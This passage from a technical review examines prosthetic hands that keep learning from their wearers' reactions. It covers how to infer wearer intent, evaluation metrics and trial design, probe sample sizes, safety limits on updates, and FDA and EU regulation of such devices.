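Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The most careful objective allows only behaviour that the person, in every state of mind, would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In several of their examples, the system can then only do nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a prosthetic hand, since a hand that never moves would change its wearer's habits more than most. A controller that stopped learning might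 be a fairer comparison. The paper's examples are all small and theoretical, and no one seems to have shown an assistive device discouraging its user in this way.

### Learning or resignation?

When a wearer stops resisting a device, they may have learned to use it well or given up on it improving, and their signals can look similar in both cases. *Choosing appropriate prosthetic ankle work to reduce the metabolic cost of individuals with transtibial amputation* describes people with a powered ankle who, at various power settings, changed their walking so that the ankle delivered less power. The study could not determine whether they felt unstable and were resisting the device or had found a more efficient way to walk.

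The silence formula overstates a device's success when the wearer has given up correcting most of its errors. A hand that is right half the time, with a wearer who corrects one error in five, has an apparent success rate of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Hahne's participant went further and had the rotation function of his own prosthesis removed. A log of that prosthesis would then have contained no rotation errors, but that would not have meant he had no use for wrist rotation.

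One way to tell the difference is to offer the wearer a working version of the abandoned function. If they take it up, their earlier silence was probably resignation. Effort is another clue, since using a learned skill usually takes less of it, while working around a fault may take more. Neither test is conclusive. A person may ignore a repaired function because the new habit has become comfortable, and Schäfer's participants felt less in control with assistance they had chosen themselves, their average score for control falling from 0.80 to 0.49 out of 1, although walking had become easier.

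### Why watching for longer is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can reveal what a person wants without some assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. In their model, a planner p turns a reward R, which represents the person's wishes, into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π, and an observer sees only π.

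Take a wearer who reopens the prosthetic hand every time it closes on a cup:

| What the wearer wants | How the wearer acts |
|---|---|
| An open hand | Does what achieves it |
| A closed hand | Always does the opposite of what would achieve it |
| Nothing in particular | Reopens the hand out of habit |

All three explanations fit every observation. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit, then so do −R and a planner that acts on the negative of the reward it is given. The same sign reversal produces inverted decoders.

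Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. One of the shortest explanations is that the person wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit. A realistic account of the person's wishes and biases is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this instead of proving it. The measure also depends somewhat on the programming language.

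They also say that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Designers can give a device such assumptions too, and these can be quite modest. For example, the methods described earlier assume that people delete wrong words or steer towards their targets.

But a modest assumption has to be one the designer is nearly sure of, because data cannot strengthen it. Suppose a device assigns a 60% probability to the wearer acting on their wishes and 40% to the wearer always acting against them, and starts with even odds on whether the wearer wants the hand open. After the wearer reopens the hand once, the device should assign a 60% probability to the wearer having wanted it open. That probability should still be 60% after a thousand reopenings, since both explanations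 predict every one of them equally well. Hardly anyone would put the chance of such a perverse wearer at 40%, and at a fraction of 1% the problem is negligible in practice.

Assumptions about particular reactions are less reliable, because they can stop being true within a day. In the example of the tired wearer, 98% of uncorrected movements were right in the morning, but only 82% were right in the evening. The evening's record would look the same if the wearer were still as alert as in the morning and the hand's accuracy had risen from 70% to 84%.

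## Measuring success when the true reward is unseen

Corrections may become less frequent because the hand has improved or because the wearer has stopped correcting its errors. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the wearer intended, which nobody records in daily use. A reward decoder's own score can't be used to check the decoder either, because every failure it misclassifies as a success raises that score.

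Laboratory researchers know which movement a user intends because they assign it, but the instruction also changes the task. A person following prompts can concentrate on one clean contraction, while someone clearing a table also has to think about the plates. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* (Campbell, Eddy and colleagues, 2024) gives this divided attention as one reason why results on prompted data predict later use weakly.

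In *Online Adaptation for Myographic Control of Natural Dexterous Hand and Finger Movements*, Betthauser, Greene and colleagues (2024) recorded intended movements without giving instructions. Nine people with intact hands moved their fingers and wrist however they liked, while a sensor glove measured the movements to provide the correct answer at each moment. This isn't possible for a missing hand. Someone with one intact hand could use it to mirror each intended movement, but they would then be doing an exercise rather than moving freely.

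### Accuracy on recorded signals

The easiest measure to obtain is offline accuracy, the share of recorded, labelled EMG windows that a classifier sorts correctly. It lets researchers compare dozens of classifiers without bringing participants back to the laboratory.

Overall accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten movements, is always wrong, and gets a separate yes-or-no score for each movement. On every trial it wrongly accepts one movement and wrongly rejects another, but it correctly rejects the other eight, so its accuracy is 80%. Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues (2015), in *Offline Accuracy*, found that correct rejections inflate overall accuracy in this way, and they recommended scoring each movement separately. But none of the offline measures they studied predicted how well people's movements would be decoded in real time.

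Later work found that classifiers can be much less accurate in real time than on recordings. In *Real‐time and offline evaluation of myoelectric pattern recognition*, Abbaspour, Naber and Ortiz Catalan tested ten hand movements with 15 able-bodied people. The best classifiers averaged above 97% on recordings and about 68% in real time.

A drop of that size matters more because the best performers offline are not always the best in use. In *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues, 2017), seven men with below-elbow amputations took the box and blocks test, in which people carry wooden blocks over a barrier one at a time. The classifier recognised the relevant hand movements 89% of the time for one man, who moved 5 blocks, and 79% of the time for another, who moved 12. Seven people are too few to measure the relationship precisely, but the team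 also tried the usual laboratory conditions, with no prosthesis on the arm and the arm in a single position. Average accuracy then exceeded 90%, but most of the men could not finish the clinical tests with those classifiers once they put the prosthesis on.

Tests on recorded signals are especially likely to underestimate a device that adapts. In the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, the controller that kept adjusting to the user's signal levels had the lowest offline accuracy of the nine controllers (59.9%). In live use, however, people reached 69% of targets with it, slightly more than with any of the calibrated controllers. Its offline accuracy was low because the test recording began with rest and contained only one short contraction of each movement, so the controller adjusted to a resting arm and misread what followed.

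Other offline measures may predict live use better. *A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* examined 32 of them and found that combinations were much better predictors than single measures. *Big data in myoelectric control* suggests that accuracy is probably a better guide for single gestures that trigger one event. That seems plausible, since the user cannot adjust such a gesture partway through.

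### Throughput, and what it leaves out

For live tests, many researchers have people move a cursor to targets of different sizes and distances, and summarise the result as throughput, which combines speed and precision. If a target is W wide and A away, its difficulty in bits is

ID = log₂(A/W + 1),

and throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken. Hariri and colleagues' easiest targets were 60 pixels wide and 600 away, which gives log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Reaching one in 3 seconds is a throughput of 1.15 bits a second. Their hardest targets, 24 pixels wide and 900 away, were worth 5.27 bits, so a person could take 4.6 seconds and earn the same score.

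The result depends on how researchers count failures. Suppose one controller reaches every easy target in 4 seconds, for a throughput of 0.87 bits a second. Another reaches half of them in 3 seconds and times out after 8 seconds on the rest. It scores 1.15 if only successes count, but 0.79 if each failure counts as 8 seconds. In Hariri and colleagues' data, counting failures cut the calibrated controllers' lead from 0.085 to 0.048 bits a second. Part of the lead came from speed settings fitted to each person, which are unrelated to recognising movements.

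Test results also depend on the choice of targets. *A real-time comparison between direct control, sequential pattern recognition control* reports that pattern recognition beat conventional muscle control on tasks that needed two joints, but that the version that could move both joints at once was less reliable when only one had to move. A test with only one kind of target would have missed one of these findings.

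Tests with real objects include the weight of the prosthetic hand and the shifting pressure in the socket, which cursor tests omit. Even in these tests, completion time doesn't show how someone did the task, and a person may lean sideways to avoid rotating the wrist. Williams, Shehata and colleagues (2024), in *A multifaceted suite of metrics for comparative myoelectric prosthesis controller research*, therefore measured task performance, control of the hand and the user's experience. The control measures included how often the grip changed direction and how long the hand stayed open before closing on an object.

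Eight people with intact arms moved pasta boxes and clothespins with a simulated prosthesis. They tried controlling it with a standard classifier and with a neural network that also took account of arm position. The network did better than the classifier on two of 48 measures of task performance and worse on two. It did better on nine of 81 control measures and worse on none. The questionnaires showed no significant difference.

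If the controllers were equal, a 5% threshold would produce about two false positives in 48 comparisons and four in 81, or somewhat fewer after the preliminary tests that Williams and colleagues ran. The task results are therefore about what chance would produce. Nine control measures point the same way, which is more convincing, but they come from the same movements and so aren't independent.

The experiment also shows how excluding data can make a controller look better than it is. In one clothespin task, the median success rate was 75% with the network and 100% with the standard classifier, largely because people dropped pins. Williams and colleagues left failed attempts out of the timing and control measures, so a hand that often dropped things could still score well on those measures. They also excluded a ninth participant who could not control the hand well enough with the standard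 classifier, and who might have gained the most from a better one.

### Replayed data and simulated users

Replaying old recordings through a new decoder is safe and repeatable, but the recorded signals don't change in response to the new decoder's output. The test can therefore be too harsh, because a live user would have corrected a small error, or too lenient, because a live user might have tensed in surprise and caused another error.

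Replay can also supply information that a real device would lack. *Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses* compared ways of updating a classifier, using recordings from ten people. The most accurate method may need true labels, which are available in a recording but not in daily use. Replay is therefore better at ruling methods out than at confirming that they work, since a method that fails even with true labels is unlikely to succeed without them.

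Simulated users do respond to the device, but the designer decides how. Hodossy and Farina chose their virtual user's muscles, reward and way of learning, and these choices affect the results. The virtual user recovered from a forced twist of the forearm in 1.1 seconds on average when trained to put its fingertips in the right place, but took 1.9 seconds when trained to match joint angles.

The greater danger is that the designer builds the same assumption into both the device and the simulated user. This may be why ASHA, the gaze-controlled arm that learned from retries, helped simulated users much more than real ones. A more informative simulation would break the assumption on purpose, for example by having the simulated user stop reacting to errors halfway through.

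### Wear time at home

A home trial replaces set tasks with real ones, and its usual measure is wear time. *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2017) is the best example. Eight men with above-elbow amputations took home a powered arm for six to eight weeks with conventional muscle control and six to eight weeks with pattern recognition, in random order. All had had surgery that gave them extra muscle signals. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sells pattern recognition systems, though the trial used none of its products.

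At the end of the home trials, the men moved three clothespins in an average of 90 seconds with pattern recognition and 137 seconds with conventional control. Seven of the eight preferred pattern recognition, but wear time barely differed, at 148 hours against 139. Four of those seven wore the arm for fewer hours with pattern recognition than with conventional control. One of them wore it for 15 hours with pattern recognition and 41 with conventional control.

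The men's reasons for leaving the arm off help explain this. They mentioned its weight, its battery, hot weather, shoulder pain and sunburn, but not poor control. If a device used wear time as its reward, that reward would partly reflect factors unrelated to control, such as the weather.

A trial's rules and the user's motivation can also influence wear time. The trial in *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation* required participants to average at least two hours of wear a day. In *Competitive motivation increased home use and improved prosthesis self-perception after Cybathlon 2020*, one man used his prosthesis more at home after training for a competition. He had also received a powered wrist and a new control program when the training began, so the increase had several possible causes.

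Even accurate wear records are a poor measure of skill. *Upper limb activity in myoelectric prosthesis users* followed 20 people prescribed myoelectric prostheses. They relied mostly on their intact arm, and how much they used the prosthesis appeared unrelated to how well they performed set tasks. Diaries are not a simple substitute for sensors, since 30% of the participants did not complete theirs.

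### Practice, order and who takes part

In the virtual reality study by Gagné and colleagues, the classifier that did not adapt scored 74% on prompted gestures before the task and 80% after it. Since the classifier had not changed, the participants had most likely learned to make clearer gestures. Researchers who only compare an adaptive device's scores before and after use would attribute this improvement by the user to the device.

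Reversing the order for half the participants can remove this error. Suppose device B is really 3 points better than device A, and practice adds 6 points to whichever comes second. People who use B second find it 9 points better, and people who use it first find it 3 points worse. The two results average to the correct 3 points. Fatigue and the novelty of a first session cancel in the same way, but only if they affect both orders equally. If people learn a habit from one device that makes them worse at using the other, the average will still be wrong.

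The order in which people try controllers can also distort their opinions. Williams and colleagues point out that their participants probably judged the first controller against their own hand, and the second partly against the first. They suggest asking people directly which controller they preferred.

The last comparison raises the larger problem that most study participants in this field have two hands. *Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback* (Chappell, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 people without a limb difference and 10 with one. The larger group tried four versions of a prosthetic hand's controls. The 10 with a limb difference all used the most elaborate version, which moved the fingers continuously and conveyed their position and force through an armband.

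On standard dexterity tests, the two groups that used this version did not differ significantly. But a difference could easily go undetected among ten people who varied so much, and some could not complete certain tasks because they were fatigued or had no working elbow. Four of the ten positioned two joints more accurately than the comparison group, but all four were controlling only two of the hand's three movements, so they had fewer movements to confuse.

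The groups differed more clearly in how the hand made them feel. People without a limb difference agreed throughout with the statement "My body feels complete". People with a limb difference agreed less as the study went on, and one went from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". People with a limb difference also found the hand more physically demanding at every stage, and their frustration varied far more from person to person. A test on able-bodied people may therefore predict how many blocks a wearer can move but not why the wearer stops using the hand. Most of the ten people with a limb difference had already rejected a myoelectric prosthesis.

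### A trial that separates the causes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a hand that learns from its wearer's reactions is better than one that keeps its original calibration. A sound trial would give each participant three versions, for a few weeks each:

- **Learning:** the hand updates itself from the wearer's reactions.
- **Frozen:** the hand keeps its calibration.
- **Sham:** the hand updates as often and by about as much as the learning version, but from reactions that the software has shuffled among movements.

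The sham is necessary because wearers will notice that a hand is changing, guess that it is learning, and perhaps try harder. If the learning version beats the sham, the wearers' reactions must have carried useful information. The sham's shuffled updates could make a hand worse, so the trial would need a limit on how far the settings can move and a quick way to restore the old ones.

Three versions can be tested in six orders, and equal numbers of people should follow each order. As far as possible, neither the wearers nor the people scoring them should know which version is in use. Hariri and colleagues kept this from the wearers in a one-hour session, but Hargrove's participants almost certainly noticed which control they had. The researchers should also name one main outcome before they start, because a trial with 129 measures will nearly always show an apparent effect on at least one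 of them by chance.

At the end of the trial, each wearer should go back to the first decoder. Suppose it was right 70% of the time in the first week and is right 78% of the time in the last, while the latest decoder reaches 86%. The first decoder has not changed, so its 8-point gain comes from the wearer or from conditions such as a better-fitting socket. The latest decoder's 8-point lead over it comes from changes in the device. Wearers may need a day or two to get used to the old decoder again before they are tested on it. Otherwise, the test will exaggerate how much the device has learned.

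Saving every version of the decoder, along with the muscle signals from movements whose purpose is known, would show whether the wearer's signals or the device changed. If the signals for "close" have moved further from those for "rotate", the wearer's signals have become clearer. If the signals are the same but the decoder's boundary between them has moved, the device has adapted.

### The price of a probe

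Measuring success requires knowing what the wearer intended at least some of the time. Probe trials provide this information. For example, a phone might display a prompt to pick up a certain cup with a certain grip, then record whether the prosthetic hand formed that grip and picked up the cup. The data from these trials must stay out of the device's training data, because otherwise the trials would amount to a calibration session spread out over time.

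The number of probes depends on the precision needed. If the true accuracy is p and the acceptable margin is d, a 95% confidence interval requires about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating an accuracy of 80% with a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or 246 probes. Williams and colleagues' participants took roughly 10 seconds to move each object, so testing one version would take about 41 minutes without rests, and testing all three would take about two hours.

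That would be tolerable if it were enough, but several common questions need more:

| Question | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Is this hand's accuracy within 5 points of 80%? | 246 |
| The same, with probes in blocks of ten whose errors tend to occur together | about 470 |
| Is one version right 85% of the time and another 80%? | about 900 for each version |
| Does the reward decoder detect 80% of failures, to within 5 points? | about 1,230 |

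The second row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between probes in the same block, because a shifted electrode spoils several in a row. Each block of ten then counts as only about five independent probes. The third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last row is so high because only failures can be used to measure how well the decoder detects failures. A hand that is right 80% of the time fails about 49 times in 246 probes, which would give a margin of error of 11 points.

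Spreading 246 probes over a month would mean about eight a day, which takes little more than a minute, but the result would be an average for the month. One day's eight probes have a margin of error of roughly 28 points, so a serious decline could go undetected for some time. Pooling many wearers' probes would give a precise average for a trial, but it would not show whether any one wearer's hand was getting worse.

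A less demanding option is for the software to ask "Was that what you wanted?" after a random sample of ordinary movements. The wearer does the task as usual until the question appears, and answering takes a second or two. The sample has to be random because asking only after doubtful movements would miss the errors that the decoder classifies as successes with high confidence. Wearers will skip some questions, probably most often when they are tired or have their hands full, so the trial should report how many went unanswered and when.

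## Limits and rules for devices that keep learning

A prosthetic hand that keeps learning will sometimes learn the wrong thing, and with only a few probes a day, the error may take weeks to detect. Designers can limit the damage in the meantime by restricting what the hand may change and how fast. The right restrictions depend on which mistakes the hand could make, because some do far more harm than others.

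### Two hands that are right 90% of the time

A reward of 1 for a right movement and 0 for a wrong one treats a slow grasp and a dropped cup of hot tea as equally bad. In this illustrative calculation, with invented numbers throughout, a slow grasp does 1 unit of harm and releasing a hot cup does 200:

| Per 1,000 movements | Hand A | Hand B | Hand C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right movements | 900 | 900 | 950 |
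| Slow grasps | 100 | 95 | 47 |
| Hot cups released | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 1,095 | 647 |

A and B earn the same reward, although B does eleven times as much harm as A. C earns the most, so a device that maximised this reward would choose C over A and do more than six times as much harm. C does more harm than A as long as a release is more than about 18 times as harmful as a slow grasp, so this result does not depend on the exact figure of 200.

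Subtracting harm from the reward would help, but rare errors give a device little to learn from. A hand that has released no hot cups in 1,000 movements could still have a true release rate as high as C's, about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

Designers therefore have good reason to set a separate rule for dangerous movements. Suppose that failing to open when the wearer wants to let go does 1 unit of harm, and opening when the wearer wants to hold on does 200. If p is the probability that the wearer wants to let go, opening is worthwhile only when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 200, or p > about 99.5%. A muscle-signal classifier will rarely reach that confidence from one 200-millisecond window, so the hand could wait until the command has lasted half a second. This would slow every release, which could itself be dangerous if the hand is stuck in a closing door.

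### Staying close to a controller that works

X2T, the gaze-typing system, stayed close to its trusted default interface by weighting its own estimates by that interface's probabilities. A stricter approach limits how often the learned controller may disagree with the default. If the two choose differently in at most 10% of situations, their accuracies can differ by at most 10 points. If a prosthetic hand's default controller is right 80% of the time, the learned controller will be right 70% to 90% of the time, however badly its reward decoder fails.

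The same limit restricts improvement. If drift lowers the default's accuracy to 60%, the learned hand can't exceed 70%, just when the wearer most needs it to adapt. The limit also applies regardless of how much each disagreement matters, so the permitted 10% could include every grasp of a full cup. X2T's results only weakly support relying on a default in a worn arm, because the sessions were short and users could undo any mistake by deleting a word.

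### Capping the change per day

A daily cap on changes to the controller limits the damage that a tired wearer's misleading reactions can do before the next check. Suppose the boundary between "rotate" and "close" may move by at most 0.25 units a day. If an electrode shifts and the boundary needs to move by 2 units, the hand takes eight days to catch up. The boundary could also drift by 7.5 units in a month if it moved 0.25 units in the same direction every day. Preventing that requires a second cap, on the total distance from the last version that passed a test.

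The evidence for moderate adaptation is fairly good. The experiments by Madduri and Yeung supported slow adaptation, although they varied its speed over minutes and did not test daily caps. However, Wilson's brain-implant simulation shows that a decoder updated too rarely may never catch up with drift.

### Exploring where mistakes are harmless

A device that learns by trial and error has to vary its movements, but the wearer of a prosthetic arm would not tolerate hundreds of random ones. The device could experiment only where a mistake would do little harm, such as with the closing speed of an empty hand or the choice between two grips that both hold a bottle. A force sensor in the fingers could keep the device from experimenting with opening the hand while it is holding something.

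A device limited to harmless experiments gets no evidence about the movements it never tries. Estimating a new policy from old trials involves dividing each reward by the probability that the device would try that movement, which is impossible when the probability is zero. Harmless experiments may also produce very little feedback, because a wearer who doesn't mind which grip the hand uses has no reason to react. Limiting the device to such experiments also conflicts with interaction-grounded learning, which needs random choices to fail most of the time, whereas a random choice among acceptable grips usually succeeds. The restriction is supported by reasoning rather than by the prosthesis experiments in earlier sections, which did not test it.

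### Training overnight and testing before release

The hand can also keep its controller fixed all day, train a new one while charging, and switch to it only if it passes a test. The wearer then has a stable hand to learn during the day, and the test stops many bad updates before anyone uses them. This approach delays adaptation by a day and requires movements whose purpose is known.

Suppose the wearer performs 50 prompted movements each evening and the candidate must classify at least 40 correctly:

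| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% |

A single candidate with 70% accuracy will probably fail the test, but if the device produces one every night for a month, the chance that at least one passes is more than 90%. The test also rejects 42% of candidates with 80% accuracy, which slows useful learning. Reusing the same 50 recordings would save the wearer effort, but the device would gradually favour candidates that happen to suit those recordings.

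Accuracy on recorded movements also predicts live performance poorly, as Hariri's comparison showed. A convincing test would include live movements with real objects, which few wearers would want to perform every evening.

### Detecting failure and undoing it

Some bad updates will still pass, so the device also needs a rule for when to stop learning. Suppose it runs eight probe trials a day and freezes its settings if the hand gets four or fewer right. If the hand is right 80% of the time, the rule will interrupt learning needlessly about once every 18 days. If accuracy falls to 50%, the rule has a 64% chance of catching the problem each day, but only a 19% chance if accuracy falls to 70%. Counting the wearer's corrections would take less effort than running probes, but the count also falls when the wearer gives up correcting the hand.

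The wearer should also be able to freeze learning or restore an earlier version of the controller. This needs a physical button or another channel that works independently of the controller, because someone whose signal for "open" has drifted can't rely on muscle signals to report it. The button should stop the learning but leave the motor running, so the wearer can still put down whatever the hand is holding.

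Restoring an old version of the decoder can cause problems if the wearer has adapted to the new one. If the wearer has learned to tense twice as hard for a decoder that is half as sensitive, restoring the old sensitivity makes the hand close at twice the intended speed. A restored version should therefore move the hand slowly at first. An undo button can also prevent useful adaptation, since a wearer may reject an update that would have helped after a day's practice. There is little direct evidence on how wearers would use an undo button.

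### US rules: permission for changes in advance

In the United States, manufacturers generally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect an authorised medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would be impractical for a prosthetic hand that retrains every night. A law enacted in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

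The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current recommendations for AI devices. It is a reissue of a December 2024 text, which is the source of the details below. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of its products or an injunction.

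A plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA will consider automatic updates and changes specific to one patient, and suggests limits on the range of automatic updates. It recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, including any effect on the hardware. If a version fails the preset criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the version. The agency also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer has a plan to restore an earlier version.

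In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer may retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor's ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original's. A similar rule for a prosthetic hand, where an accidental release is worse than a slow grasp, would permit an update that reduces slow grasps only if accidental releases do not become more common. Checking this would take thousands of movements, because accidental releases are rare.

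A device that learns from an individual wearer fits the scheme in principle but is hard to test in the way the FDA recommends. The agency says that test data should typically represent the intended users and generally come from several sites, but a personalised decoder has only one user. A manufacturer could perhaps test the learning procedure on many people, then set limits that every wearer's prosthetic hand must stay within. None of the agency's worked examples involves a prosthesis.

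A more basic obstacle is that most arm prostheses may never enter the scheme. The federal regulation in eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component* puts powered hands, wrists and elbows in class I, the lowest-risk class, and exempts them from premarket notification. The FDA authorises change plans only as part of a marketing submission, which the manufacturer of an exempt hand probably does not file. The exemption has limits, so an unusual design might still need review. The scheme is more relevant to implanted brain-computer interfaces, which need authorisation before sale.

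### EU rules: two laws and a later deadline

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to these devices, but the AI Act's main duties for AI in medical devices do not yet. The law firm Bird & Bird gives 2 August 2027 as their original start date. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade body Leaseurope, that law postponed the date for high-risk AI embedded in products to 2 August 2028.

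Many arm prostheses may be exempt from those duties. Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk only if a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, has to assess it. Ordinary class I devices do not meet this condition, according to joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which represents the member states. MDCG's *Practical issues and examples* (2021) states that non-invasive devices are class I unless a more specific rule applies. Software that drives a device takes the same class as the device, according to a template from OpenRegulatory. A powered arm worn on the skin is therefore probably class I, though its manufacturer would have to check the rules for powered devices. Implants fall into a higher class and would be high-risk.

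The AI Act and the MDR treat learning in high-risk devices differently. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the manufacturer specified at the original assessment does not count as one. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that the MDR has no such exception. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect safety or performance, and the notified body decides what further assessment to require.

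The MDCG and the AI Board recommend applying the AI Act's exception under the MDR as well. Hogan Lovells welcome this but doubt that every notified body will follow non-binding advice that could expose it to liability. They also point out that the MDR requires software to be repeatable, and that a learning device can't meet this requirement if it means always giving the same output for the same input. When they wrote, the EU had no guidance on how to draft a change plan. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a December 2025 proposal from the European Commission would make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices.

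A high-risk device that learns from one person can fit the EU scheme if its manufacturer specifies the permitted changes beforehand, but manufacturers can't yet be sure what a notified body will accept. For an ordinary class I prosthetic arm, the manufacturer does the safety assessment itself.

### Who has to notice harm?

Both US and EU rules make the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring these devices. The FDA expects manufacturers with change plans to monitor safety and performance as their devices change. In the EU, the MDR requires manufacturers to keep a device safe throughout its use. The AI Act will also require automatic event logs for high-risk devices and place duties on "deployers", such as hospitals. But someone who uses a device for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, as the MDCG explains, so a wearer at home has no duty to monitor it.

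It would be unfair to give wearers that duty, but the manufacturer can't easily do it without their help. A log can show that the hand opened, but not whether the wearer wanted it to. The manufacturer may hear about a scald, but probably not about a function the wearer has stopped using. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track diagnostic errors that are too minor to count as adverse events. Asking the same about unwanted movements would help reveal gradual failures in prostheses.

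### Consent to all-day recording

A device that learns from its wearer's reactions may need to record their signals all day. EU device law explicitly requires informed consent for clinical investigations, but in ordinary use it relies more on clear information, according to the MDCG. Manufacturers that use personal data to develop high-risk AI must also comply with the EU's general data protection law and be open about why they originally collected the data.

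Consent to a learning hand at a fitting appointment should not count as consent to every later use of the recordings. Muscle signals could reveal when a person is tired or takes the arm off, and a camera that reads the wearer's face may also record other people in the room. If the device learns without sending recordings elsewhere, the manufacturer holds less private data but also has less evidence of harm. As a compromise, the device could delete the raw signals after each update and share only probe results and a version history, and the manufacturer could ask separately about any other use. Wearers who refuse would still need a hand that works, so the manufacturer would have to offer a version that does not learn.
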